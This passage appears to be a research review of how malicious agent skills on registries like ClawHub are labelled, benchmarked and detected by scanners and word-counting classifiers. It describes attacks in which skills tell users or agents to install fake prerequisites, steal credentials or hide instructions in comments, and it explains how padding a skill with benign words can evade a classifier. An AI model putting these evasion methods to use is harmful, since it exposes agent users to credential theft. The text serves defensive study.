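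Koc and his co-authors have an interest in this question. OpenClaw runs ClawHub and ClawScan, and NVIDIA makes SkillSpector. In their explanation, they do not fault any of the scanners. They do publish their data and discuss the main weaknesses of their labels. But the ClawScan documentation claims they found that a combination of scanners and a judge works better than any single scanner. They could not have shown this, because they measured agreement between tools and had no independent record of which skills were risky.

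In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) provide such a record on a small scale. They sampled 180 of the 276 ClawHub skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. Two reviewers labelled these without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader standard than malice.

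| Scanner | Share of reviewers' flags it also flagged (recall) | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner (unnamed) | 61.1% | 67.4% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 50.7% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 74.8% |

The reviewers flagged an estimated 24.2% of the skills in the pool that no scanner had flagged, so the scanners don't reliably cover each other's gaps. Xiong and Zhang argue that low overlap is not evidence that scanners complement each other, and their results support this. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scanners looking at different things, but a good deal of it comes from misses and false alarms. The pool had only 276 skills, all unchanged since March, so the exact rates may not hold for the rest of ClawHub.

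### Human review

A human reviewer can consider whether a skill needs the access it uses and whether its author disclosed that access, but this takes a lot of time. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), two experienced security analysts spent about two person-months on labelling. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand but says there was no time to review everything the detectors had flagged.

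Researchers therefore often review only the skills that a tool has flagged. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a detector on about 150,000 skills and flagged 620. Two authors reviewed each flagged skill, a third settled disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. This review removed false alarms but could not find malicious skills that the detector had missed. A classifier trained on such labels learns only from the kinds of attack the detector could recognise.

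Reviewers also disagree, and reading more code would not always settle their disagreements. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats*, the reviewers counted a code vulnerability as real only if input controlled by the agent could reach a dangerous command. Of 30 disagreements, 17 were about whether the agent or the human operator sets an environment variable, a value that a program reads from the system around it. The answer depends on how people use the skill, which the package may not show.

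Another team may disagree with labels that the original reviewers agreed on. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* re-examined the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in MalSkillBench. Two security researchers had already verified each of these skills for Guo and colleagues. Removing copies left 193 distinct skills. The new reviewers called 148 of them malicious and 19 benign. They put the other 26 in two intermediate groups, one for harmful behaviour with a legitimate purpose and one for skills whose intent was unclear.

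### Behaviour confirmed by running the skill

Running a skill can show that it sends a password to a stranger, while someone reading the code can only infer this. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested skills from the registries skills.rest and SkillsMP this way in January 2026.

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from the two registries | 98,380 |
| Matched at least one suspicious pattern | 4,287 |
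| Showed at least one warning sign when run | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious by both reviewers | 157 |

The researchers began by searching every SKILL.md and script for 14 patterns, such as reading saved credentials or downloading and running outside code. They also used a language model to help find manipulative instructions, which fixed search patterns often miss. They then ran each of the 4,287 matches in a container, an isolated environment that recorded network traffic, file access and system calls. Each container held fake API keys and SSH keys, so a skill that sent one to an outside server provided direct evidence of theft.

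The researchers ran each skill three to five times to bring out any hidden behaviour, using varied inputs, some written by a language model from the skill's description. A skill went to human review if it sent out the fake credentials, made undocumented network connections, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights. Two authors then independently studied the logs and code and compared the skill's behaviour with its documentation. Both had to consider the skill at least probably malicious for it to count as malicious. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.89).

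This is much better evidence than a scanner's flag, but 157 is not a count of all the malicious skills in the two registries. The researchers set aside the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, running only a small sample of them to test the method's accuracy. Each run was limited to 60 seconds and would have missed an attack that waited longer or needed a real company's computer to activate. The warning signs also suit some attacks better than others, and a skill that quietly told the agent to favour one supplier might produce none of them.

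The number of attacks the runs missed is very uncertain. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and classed 93.2% of them as dormant malware whose trigger had not gone off. If that rate held for all 4,130, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, nearly 25 times as many as they confirmed. But they identified these triggers by review and did not observe the attacks. The 93.2% figure also fits poorly with their account of 605 skills that showed warning signs but that human reviewers did not confirm as malicious. They considered most of those skills benign tools.

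Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for the whole method, but this figure also deserves caution. The test used 150 skills that the method had already confirmed as malicious and 150 that had matched none of its patterns, so the method had helped choose both the positive and the negative examples. They also cite the registries' removal of all 157 skills as outside confirmation. This is some support, although a registry may remove a skill as a precaution after a security team reports it.

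*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* later re-examined the 157 skills, accepting 95 as malicious, relabelling 34 as benign and putting the other 28 in the intermediate groups. The two studies may have applied different standards, since Liu and colleagues count hidden functions and manipulative instructions among the signs of abuse, while the later study required evidence of intent to compromise the user. A log can show that a skill contacted an undocumented server, but someone still has to decide whether the author was stealing data or had just written poor documentation.

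The 157 skills are also less varied than a reader might expect, because one publisher produced 85 of them from a single template, each posing as a different brand. A classifier that learned only to recognise that template could appear good at finding malicious skills in general.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, changed a skill's label from suspicious to malicious only if the log from running it contained a concrete trace of harm. They ran a skill only after both a language model and a separate marketplace scanner had flagged it. As in the study by Liu and colleagues, a less resource-intensive filter determined which skills got the stronger test. Guo and colleagues instead used sandbox checks to verify attacks they had generated themselves.

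### Training on a language model's verdicts

Confirmed labels are few, while automated ones number in the tens of thousands. If a language model produced the automated labels, a classifier trained on them learns to predict that model's labels. Testing it on more of the same labels measures how well it does this, not how well it identifies risky skills.

Suppose the model labels 80% of skills correctly, and a classifier reproduces 90% of the model's labels on new skills. The classifier's test score is 90%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whether the model's labels were right or wrong where the two disagreed. If the model often labeled legitimate browser tools as suspicious, a classifier that copied this error would score higher than one that judged those tools correctly.

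ClawHub's labels have this problem at more than one level. For 56.3% of suspicious skills, SkillSpector was the only scanner to raise a flag. SkillSpector uses a language model, and its output went to the language model that issued the verdict. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the two may agree because they work in similar ways. Any other language model tested against these verdicts may agree with them for the same reason. Hu and colleagues used labels that come mostly from VirusTotal and a language-model judge, and the judge classified about 20% of VirusTotal's detections as benign.

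A classifier that imitates an LLM judge can still be useful. OpenClaw reports running ClawScan on thousands of new skills and versions every day, using millions of GPT-5.5 input and output tokens. A small classifier that predicted most of ClawScan's verdicts with little compute could help decide which skills to examine first. Agreement with ClawScan is the right measure for that purpose, but showing that the classifier recognises risky skills requires labels from another source.

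### Combining scanners that disagree

Weak supervision makes training labels from several unreliable sources without knowing beforehand how reliable each one is. Koc and colleagues suggest it as a starting point for work on their dataset but do not try it. In its simplest form, each scanner votes on whether a skill is risky. The method estimates each scanner's accuracy from how often the scanners agree, then gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate.

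It may seem odd that agreement alone could reveal accuracy. Suppose scanners A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, each equally often on risky and harmless skills, and make their errors independently. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. For any two scanners with accuracies *a* and *b*, the relationship is:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1) × (2*b* − 1)

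Three scanners form three pairs, and each pair's agreement rate gives one equation, so there are three equations for the three unknown accuracies. In this example, the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%. Solving the equations recovers the accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, provided the scanners do better than chance.

The next step is to weight the votes. Suppose that A flags a skill, B and C pass it, and risky and harmless skills are equally common. A's flag multiplies the odds that the skill is risky by 0.9/0.1, or 9. B's pass divides them by 4, and C's divides them by 7/3, which leaves odds of 27 to 28, or a probability of about 49%. A majority vote would label the skill harmless, but the weighted label shows that the case is almost even, and a classifier can train on the 49% directly.

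This simple version fails on ClawHub's data. By the counts that Koc and colleagues published, VirusTotal and static analysis agree on 87.4% of skills, static analysis and SkillSpector on 55.1%, and VirusTotal and SkillSpector on 53.3%. With these rates, the equations imply that static analysis is right 104% of the time, so the assumptions must be wrong. A pass from VirusTotal probably does not indicate that a skill has modest authority, and the scanners probably make errors at different rates on risky and harmless skills.

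A better model would let a scanner abstain on risks it doesn't check for, and would estimate the scanner's accuracy separately for each kind of risk. It would also have to account for shared errors. If two scanners use similar language models and make the same mistake, treating them as independent would count that mistake as two pieces of evidence.

No weighting can recover a risk that every scanner misses, so the method still needs to be checked against some human labels. The human-labelled subset that Koc and colleagues suggest would give extra weight to disputed cases. It would also need a fair number of skills that no scanner flagged, because Xiong and Zhang's reviewers found concerns in about a quarter of such skills.

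## How test sets are built and split

A detector's score depends on which skills are in the test and how closely they resemble the ones it was trained on. Researchers can collect malicious skills from registries, but attackers publish in large batches, so hundreds of skills may represent only a few attacks. Researchers can also create malicious skills themselves. These are more varied but may contain traces that real attacks don't have.

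Two large, similarly named test sets from 2026 are meant to address these problems. MalSkillBench, by Guo and colleagues, combines skills found in the wild with generated ones. MaliciousSkillBench draws on MalSkillBench and 12 other public collections.

### Why wild skills are a poor test alone

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from the wild by starting with public security reports and searching ClawHub for other skills by the same accounts. They recovered deleted skills from version histories. Most of the 703 skills (607, or 86.3%) use the same delivery pattern, in which a useful-looking skill includes instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Two of the 50 accounts published 81% of the skills, and about a third belong to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency.

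A detector that only looked for the fake prerequisite would have a recall of 86.3% on this collection. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found that only 193 of the 703 skills are distinct. The search method probably adds to the concentration, since it included searching known accounts for more skills. Hossain and colleagues also built their test set from confirmed malicious skills in the OpenClaw ecosystem, including ClawHavoc samples, so it may have a similar bias.

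### Adding generated and harmless skills

To cover attacks that are rare in the wild, Guo and colleagues defined 108 attack types. Each type combines a location (code, instructions or both), one of the 15 malicious behaviours and a way of working the attack into the skill. A language model then wrote candidate skills for every type and presented them as ordinary skills.

Each candidate skill had to pass a sandbox test. A coding agent received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, while monitoring software recorded network connections, file access and new processes. The skill passed if the record contained a predefined sign of the intended harm, or if a second language model judged with at least 70% confidence that the harm had occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed.

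The sandbox evidence is strongest for attacks that run code. Half of the accepted code attacks produced seven or more matching events. Attacks that exist only in instructions leave no such record, so they were accepted mainly on the second model's reading of the agent's answer. That model also accepted a skill if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused to follow it. So some of the 1,300 instruction-only skills may never have misled an agent, although they do contain an attack.

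The test also removes some attacks that failed with this agent but might still work with another. It accepted 94.5% of code attacks but only 75.8% of instruction attacks, and 62.5% of those hidden in places such as comments or invisible characters.

Two researchers checked a random sample of 300 accepted skills and agreed with every label. If the sample is representative, the error rate is probably below about 1%. Agreement was much higher than human reviewers usually reach on real skills, presumably because the intended attack was known from the start.

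Guo and colleagues also included 27 malicious samples from the test suites of existing tools, for a total of 3,944. For harmless skills, they took 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. False alarms on these would affect the most users, and attackers often imitate them. However, the harmless labels are based on ClawHub's screening and download counts, and the counts can be faked.

The generated skills are modeled on the names, descriptions and structure of skills on SkillsMP, while the harmless ones come from ClawHub. A classifier trained on this data could therefore separate the two classes partly by marketplace or by the language model's writing style. This matters less for a ready-made scanner, which is not trained on the test set.

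### How the choice of skills changes the ranking

Guo and colleagues ran 12 detector configurations on the full set and then calculated recall on the wild skills alone. The table shows five of the configurations.

| Tool | Recall on all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall on the 703 wild skills |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% |
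| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |

VirusTotal's recall is 66 points higher on the wild skills. It ranks ninth of the 12 configurations on the full set, far behind AI-Infra-Guard, but it outperforms AI-Infra-Guard on the wild skills because it caught 99.3% of those that deliver malware, which make up most of the collection. It caught only 9.1% of the wild skills that steal credentials.

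Guo and colleagues' results for individual behaviours imply that Sentry's scanner found at least 648 of the 703 wild skills, or 92%. That puts VirusTotal third at best, although they write that it and Cisco's scanner lead on these skills. The change in ranking is still large, but the best tool on the full set also did well on the wild skills.

VirusTotal's overall recall of 21.6% depends on how many skills the researchers added to those from the wild, so it should not be treated as the tool's true recall. By subtraction, VirusTotal found about 7% of the added skills. Newly generated attacks may also lower its recall, since it works partly by recognising known malware. Recall for each kind of attack would be more useful to a registry, which could combine it with an estimate of how common each kind is among its own uploads.

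### How MaliciousSkillBench merges 13 collections

*MaliciousSkillBench* starts from fixed versions of 13 public collections. To qualify, a malicious entry needs the text of an actual skill and evidence of malice stronger than a scanner's verdict. Eleven collections had malicious skills that qualified. The ClawHub data published by Koc and colleagues had none, because all its labels are automated.

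| Stage | Malicious skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Qualifying records from 11 collections | 8,414 |
| After removing identical texts | 7,562 |
| After removing texts that differ only in formatting | 7,539 |
| After removing texts with conflicting labels | 7,505 |

The researchers found identical texts by comparing hashes. They then standardised details such as line endings and blank lines and compared hashes again. MalSkillBench alone contained 514 extra copies.

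Removing copies does not deal with skills that share a template but differ in a name or a web address. To find these, the researchers replaced names, addresses, file paths and similar details with placeholders and calculated a similarity score for pairs of skills:

similarity = 0.36*P* + 0.28*W* + 0.14*L* + 0.12*B* + 0.10*C*

*P* is the overlap in three-word sequences, *W* compares word frequencies, *L* is the overlap in structural lines, and *B* is the overlap in words for actions such as reading files or sending data. *C* measures how much of one text's wording also appears in the other. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.68 links two skills.

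All skills connected by such links, directly or through other skills, form a structural family. This produced 4,588 families, of which 3,219 contain a single skill and the largest contains 146. A language model compared 72 pairs of skills from within families and judged that every pair shared a template. It did not check for similar skills across families, so some near-copies may still be in different families.

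In the last step in the table, the researchers removed all 34 texts that had both malicious and harmless labels, without trying to decide which label was right. For example, a collection called AgentTrap used the same spreadsheet skill in four test cases, two labelled malicious and two harmless. The labels may have described the whole test case, including files and circumstances outside the skill.

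They were equally strict about harmless skills. Of 48,217 candidates, they accepted 2,251 that included the skill's text and reasonably strong evidence that the skill was harmless. Removing copies and conflicts left 2,235. They accepted none of MalSkillBench's 4,000 harmless skills into this group. The final benchmark has 9,740 skills, 77% of them malicious.

### Random, unseen-family and unseen-source splits

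To test a trained classifier, researchers divide the skills into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the threshold, and a test set that they use only at the end. *MaliciousSkillBench* provides three main ways to do this:

| Split | What stays on one side | What training and test can still share | Test set (malicious / harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Identical texts | Families and collections | 1,501 / 447 |
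| Unseen-family | Identical texts and malicious families | Collections and near-copies of harmless skills | 1,501 / 447 |
| Unseen-source | Identical texts and whole collections | Some malicious families | 839 / 545 |

The random split puts 70% of skills in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 20% in the test set, with the same share of malicious skills in each. The unseen-family split uses the same proportions but keeps each malicious family within a single set. The unseen-source split reserves the SkillHarm, ATR Skill Security Benchmark and SkillFortifyBench collections for the test set.

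To see why families matter, suppose a collection has ten malicious skills. Six come from one template, and each claims to convert a different file format but tells the user to install the same fake helper. The other four have nothing in common. A classifier learns to recognise only the template's wording.

Suppose a dataset has ten risky skills, six written from one template and four unrelated, and a classifier learns to recognize only the template. A random split might put three template skills and two others in each of the training and test sets. The classifier would catch the three template skills in the test set and miss the other two, for a recall of 60%. In an unseen-family split with all six template skills in training, the test set would contain only the four unrelated ones, and recall would be 0%. Removing identical texts would not have exposed this reliance on the template, because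 each of the six names a different file format.

More generally, if *s* is the share of malicious test skills whose family also appears in training, the result is a weighted average:

measured recall = *s* × recall on seen families + (1 − *s*) × recall on new families

In the example, this is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 0% = 60%. As an attacker publishes more copies, *s* tends to increase and the score becomes a less useful measure of performance on new attacks.

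In the real benchmark, 540 families have members on more than one side of the random split, but the effect on scores seems to be small. *SkillScreen* used a version of the random split that distributes each collection evenly, and about half of its malicious test skills came from families seen in training. Its recall was 98.8% on seen families and 97.4% on new ones, so the overlap raised overall recall by only about 0.7 points. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, the best word-counting classifier's macro-F1 was 0.016 lower on the unseen-family split than on the random split, and 0.267 lower on the unseen-source split.

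Near-copies are therefore not the main reason for high scores on this benchmark. Classifiers trained on other data could still depend on them much more, especially if one template dominates, as in the wild part of MalSkillBench. The unseen-family test provides little evidence of how a detector would handle a large new campaign, because about 90% of its malicious families have only one member and none has more than two.

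Holding out whole collections still leaves some near-copies of training skills in the test set. SkillHarm is in the unseen-source test, but 26 of its families also include skills from SkillSafetyBench, which is in the training data. *SkillScreen* reports that 38% of the malicious test skills belong to families that also occur in training, and most of this overlap is probably between those two collections.

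The same problem can affect a test on another team's data. MalSkillBench shares 90 texts with a collection called Agent Skill Malware, and these texts account for 73% of that collection's malicious records. A researcher who trained on MalSkillBench and used Agent Skill Malware as an independent test would mostly measure recall on skills the classifier had already seen.

### Scarce harmless skills

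The benchmark has fewer than a third as many harmless skills as malicious ones, and the harmless ones come from only five collections. One of these, SkillTrustBench, supplied 73% of the accepted harmless records. In the unseen-source split, it supplies 1,478 of the 1,521 harmless training skills, or 97%.

The test's 545 harmless skills are also unusual. *SkillScreen* describes 455 of them, all from the ATR collection, as security tools. The other 90 are short synthetic skills from SkillFortifyBench, made from the same template as that collection's malicious skills. For example, one harmless skill checks disk space, while its malicious counterpart deletes files. A high false-positive rate on this test means that a classifier wrongly flags many harmless skills from these two collections, but the rate could be quite different on ordinary uploads.

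The small numbers also prevent the benchmark from confirming very low false-positive rates. Even if a detector flagged none of the 447 harmless skills in the random test, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.7%, or seven false alarms per 1,000 harmless uploads.

The stricter rules make the harmless set smaller and less varied, but they keep out the malicious skills that would get in if the set were simply assembled from skills that scanners had passed. They also exclude the many skills labelled vulnerable or uncertain. Such borderline skills are common in a registry, so the benchmark is probably easier than the task there.

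### Collections that reveal the label

Six of the 11 collections contributed only malicious skills, so a classifier that recognises a collection's style can often infer the label without identifying the attack.

The counts in *SkillScreen* show how much this could matter in the unseen-family split. Imagine a detector that knows only which collection a skill came from. It flags everything from the six malicious-only collections and passes everything else. It would catch 1,147 of 1,500 malicious test skills, or 76%, without a single false alarm, and its macro-F1 would be 0.79. (These totals leave out a few skills whose exact text is not public.)

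The benchmark does not give detectors the name of the collection, but the text may reveal it. The researchers found lines in 888 documents marking where an original SKILL.md began or ended, left over from the process that created the skills. They removed these and six other kinds of leftover text, changing 1,771 documents in all. The best word-counting classifier's macro-F1 on the random split fell only from 0.932 to 0.914, so it did not depend heavily on these traces. A model that used only document length and counts of lines, headings, code blocks and links did poorly, with a macro-F1 of 0.486. Neither test rules out subtler differences between collections in vocabulary or writing style.

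The unseen-source split makes it harder for a classifier to benefit from a familiar style, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a new source, because the collections also differ in the kinds of attack, the way people assigned labels and the share of malicious skills. All 728 SkillHarm skills in the test are malicious, while 96% of the ATR skills are harmless. Results on this split are best read as a stress test on three particular collections.

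### Labels that depend on unseen code

The classifiers in *MaliciousSkillBench* read only SKILL.md, but most of the malicious labels apply to complete packages. If the harmful part is in a script, the classifier may receive a harmless document labelled malicious. Such a document contains no evidence of the attack, and training on it may teach the classifier to flag ordinary text.

*SkillScreen* gives examples from the 42 malicious test skills that its model missed in all five training runs. Several describe ordinary tools, such as an icon generator and a data-analysis toolkit, and their SKILL.md files contain no clear sign of an attack. Others do contain suspicious instructions, so not all of the misses are due to the labels. The 42 are less than 3% of the malicious test skills, but the model missed a much larger share of some small collections, including 27% of the 61 skills from the registry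 study by Liu and colleagues.

The check for conflicting labels finds a malicious skill with an innocent-looking SKILL.md only if the same file also appears with a harmless label, so it would miss one whose SKILL.md is unique. Researchers could report results separately for attacks in code and attacks in instructions, but *MaliciousSkillBench* records that distinction for only 1,466 of its 7,505 malicious skills.

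## Classifiers that count words

The simplest trained classifiers for skills count the words in a skill's files, multiply each count by a weight learned from labelled examples, and add up the results. They don't account for what sentences mean, but they run without a graphics processor, and a reviewer can see exactly which words raised a skill's score.

The forerunners are classifiers for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (Sejfia and Schäfer, 2022) reduced each new version of a package to eleven features. Nine describe the version's contents, such as whether it has an installation script, opens network connections or generates code as it runs, and how those contents have changed since the previous version. The other two are the time since the previous version and the type of update. A decision tree, which classifies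 a package through a series of yes-or-no questions, did best. In tests on 1,790 labelled versions, 98% of the versions it flagged were malicious, but it found only 43% of the malicious versions.

Some later npm classifiers use different evidence, such as the commands that packages execute. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used these in *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning* and reached an AUROC of 0.91 on nearly 2,000 packages. A registry would have to run each upload to record its commands. Features of the code itself are available at upload, but about nine in ten ClawHub skills contain no code, so their words are the obvious substitute.

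### Weighting words with TF-IDF

A word-counting classifier first turns each skill into a long list of numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary. Raw counts would make "the" and "file" the most important words in almost every skill. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects this by giving more weight to words that few documents contain. In its basic form, the value of a word in a document is:

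TF-IDF = count × ln(*N* / *n*)

Here *count* is how often the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of training documents and *n* is the number of them that contain the word. A word found in every document has a weight of 0 however often it occurs, because ln(1) is 0.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, use a common variant:

TF-IDF = (1 + ln *count*) × (1 + ln((1 + *N*) / (1 + *n*)))

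The first logarithm limits the effect of repetition, so ten occurrences of a word count about 3.3 times as much as one. The 1s added in the second part prevent division by zero and leave common words with a small value. The classifier then divides the values for a document by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that long documents don't get larger values just for being long.

Wang and colleagues' vocabulary also includes pairs of adjacent words. It leaves out words and pairs that occur in only one training document or in more than 99.5% of training documents. It has at most 120,000 entries.

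### Turning the values into a probability

Logistic regression multiplies each TF-IDF value *x* by a learned weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p* that the skill is risky:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … 

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and larger totals bring it closer to 100%. Words with positive weights are evidence of risk, and those with negative weights are evidence against it.

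Training finds the weights and the constant that make this quantity as small as possible:

½ × (sum of squared weights) + *C* × (sum of ln(1 + e^(−*yz*)) over all training skills)

*y* is 1 for a risky skill and −1 for a harmless one. The first part penalizes large weights, which might otherwise fit chance patterns in the training data. The second part grows when the classifier gives a skill a wrong score, especially a confident one. *C* sets the balance between the two, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1.

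A linear support vector machine, or SVM, uses the same weighted sum but a different penalty for errors. Only training skills close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the weights. It flags a skill when *z* is at least 0 and does not produce a probability.

### A skill scored by hand

Suppose a skill's instructions consist of one sentence: "To convert a PDF, download the helper and run the helper." The classifier was trained on 999 skills and has a vocabulary of five words. All the numbers in this example, including the weights, are invented.

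| Word | Count | Training skills with the word | TF-IDF | After scaling | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helper | 2 | 19 | 8.32 | 0.83 | +2.0 | +1.66 |
| download | 1 | 199 | 2.61 | 0.26 | +1.5 | +0.39 |
| run | 1 | 499 | 1.69 | 0.17 | +0.5 | +0.08 |
| convert | 1 | 99 | 3.30 | 0.33 | −0.5 | −0.16 |
| pdf | 1 | 99 | 3.30 | 0.33 | −1.0 | −0.33 |

For "helper", the TF-IDF value is (1 + ln 2) × (1 + ln(1,000 / 20)), or 1.69 × 4.91 = 8.32. Dividing 8.32 by 10.03, the square root of the sum of the five squared values, gives 0.83. The contributions add up to 1.64. With a constant of −1, *z* is 0.64 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.64)), or about 65%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the skill.

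The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the classifier ignores word order. "To convert a PDF, run the helper. Never download the helper" would get almost the same score, unless "never" had a strong weight. Counting word pairs helps a little, because "never download" can then have its own weight, but only if the pair occurs often enough in the training skills.

Second, an attacker can dilute the suspicious words. If the skill mentioned "convert" and "pdf" ten times each, the scaled value of "helper" would fall from 0.83 to 0.47. The probability would drop from 65% to 33%, and the skill would pass with its harmful instruction unchanged.

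### Twelve classifiers on ClawHub

Hu and colleagues tested classifiers of this kind on skills from ClawHub. They collected 26,502 skills and kept 11,010 that had a risk label and enough information to classify. Half were labelled suspicious, and the classifiers had to identify these as risky. The researchers randomly assigned 8,808 skills to training and 2,202 to testing. They describe this as an 8:1 split, but the counts give 4:1. The counts are probably right, since the published scores correspond to whole numbers of skills in a test set of 1,101 risky and 1,101 harmless ones.

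They trained twelve standard classifiers, seven of which are in the table below. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Features | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,910 | 72.62% | 72.48% | 27.2% | 78.95% |
| Small neural network | 128 | 71.00% | 76.75% | 34.8% | 77.49% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 256 | 70.53% | 77.29% | 36.2% | 77.01% |
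| Gradient boosting (trees that correct earlier ones) | 256 | 69.98% | 73.48% | 33.5% | 77.63% |
| Linear SVM | 40,910 | 68.58% | 68.39% | 31.2% | 74.94% |
| Naive Bayes (word frequencies in each class) | 40,910 | 68.21% | 67.67% | 31.2% | 74.17% |
| Nearest neighbours (most similar training skills) | 128 | 64.67% | 56.41% | 27.1% | 71.25% |

The paper mentions TF-IDF only for a separate analysis that groups skills by function, but a set of 40,910 features suggests a vocabulary of words. The classifiers with 128 or 256 features presumably used a compressed version of it.

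Logistic regression had the highest accuracy and AUROC. It caught 798 of the 1,101 risky skills and wrongly flagged 300 of the 1,101 harmless ones. That is clearly better than guessing, which would be right half the time, but it is not accurate enough for a registry to use to block uploads.

The order of the leading classifiers is less certain. Logistic regression beat the neural network by only 1.6 points, and chance alone could shift an accuracy measured on 2,202 skills by about two points in either direction. Logistic regression beat the linear SVM by four points, but that is weak evidence that it is the better method in general, because Wang and colleagues found that the linear SVM did better on their benchmark.

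The 72.62% could be too high for skills from new publishers. Hu and colleagues found that the publishers with the most risky skills also tended to have the most skills overall, and many were companies with no apparent malicious purpose. A random split puts skills from one publisher in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can gain accuracy by recognising a publisher's usual phrases. The researchers did not test the classifier on publishers absent from the training set.

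Chinese text may have lowered the scores. In the analysis of functions, 3,882 of the 21,381 skills were in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a word counter designed for English may treat a whole phrase as one word that appears nowhere else. Hu and colleagues used a suitable method to split Chinese text into words in that analysis, but they do not explain how they prepared Chinese text for the classifiers.

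The automated labels can also depend on a mismatch between a skill's behaviour and its metadata, which a word counter cannot detect. In a March verdict in ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), GPT-5-mini labelled a skill for analysing GitHub projects suspicious, partly because the skill read a GitHub login token that its metadata did not declare.

A count of the words in this skill would include the token's name but would not show that its declaration was missing. At best, the classifier could learn that ClawHub often labels skills with login tokens as suspicious, and it would then wrongly flag skills that declare their tokens properly.

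### Which inputs matter

Hu and colleagues retrained logistic regression with one input removed at a time (an ablation) to find out which information the classifier relied on. The third column gives the changes in accuracy as numbers of test skills.

| Input removed | Accuracy | Change in correct verdicts (of 2,202) | AUROC | Change in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.62% | – | 78.95% | – |
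| Main documentation | 70.07% | −56 | 76.57% | −2.38 |
| Changelog | 70.21% | −53 | 78.12% | −0.83 |
| File paths | 70.57% | −45 | 78.33% | −0.62 |
| Name | 71.48% | −25 | 79.12% | +0.17 |
| Folder structure | 71.66% | −21 | 78.29% | −0.66 |
| Tags | 72.25% | −8 | 78.87% | −0.08 |
| Summary | 72.84% | +5 | 78.91% | −0.04 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the main documentation matters most. The AUROC figures support this, since removing it lowers AUROC almost three times as much as removing any other input. The difference in accuracy is small, with only three more skills misclassified when the documentation is removed than when the changelog is. The changelog's importance is surprising, because authors rarely mention a new version's dangers in their notes. Perhaps publishers reuse the same notes, which would help the classifier recognise them.

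Even without the documentation, the classifier was right 70% of the time, so most of the information it used must also be available from other inputs. For example, the subject of a cryptocurrency trading skill is probably clear from its name, tags and file paths. If ClawHub's tools label such skills suspicious more often, knowing the subject helps the classifier guess the label, whether or not a given skill is dangerous.

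The evidence about the summary is weaker. Removing the summary raised accuracy by 0.22 points, or about five of the 2,202 test skills, and a different random split could easily reverse such a small difference. The classifier caught eight more risky skills but wrongly flagged three more harmless ones, and its AUROC fell slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that some risky skills have harmless-looking summaries that mislead classifiers. A simpler explanation is that SKILL.md already describes the skill, so the summary adds little.

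The paper by Hu and colleagues does not show whether a registry would gain much by giving a word-counting classifier the scripts as well as the documentation. The paper lists code among the experiment's inputs, but none of the ablation's seven rows removes it. File paths and folder structure indicate that a package contains a script, but not what the script does.

### The comparison with a language model

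Hu and colleagues write that logistic regression is less than eight points behind a classifier based on a large language model, for which they report 80%. The two figures do not seem to measure the same thing. If they did, this would be a good result for a method that needs so little computation.

The paper doesn't describe a test of a language model on the 2,202 skills. The 80% probably comes from an earlier comparison of ClawHub's automated labels, in which the language model classified about 20% of VirusTotal's detections as benign and so agreed with VirusTotal on the other 80%.

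If so, the 80% is the model's recall, taking VirusTotal's detections as correct. It excludes the skills that VirusTotal passed, so it does not reflect the model's false alarms. A model that flagged every skill would score 100% on this measure but only 50% for accuracy on the balanced test set. The nearest equivalent for logistic regression is its recall of 72.48%, but that was measured on different skills with different labels, so the experiment does not establish how far word counting is behind a language model.

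### Results on MaliciousSkillBench

Wang and colleagues tested word counting on skills whose labels had stronger evidence. They trained logistic regression and a linear SVM on the words and word pairs in SKILL.md, and another SVM on the file's sequences of three to five characters.

| Classifier | Macro-F1, random split | Macro-F1, unseen families | Macro-F1, unseen sources | Recall, unseen sources | False-positive rate, unseen sources |
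|---|---|---|---|---|---|
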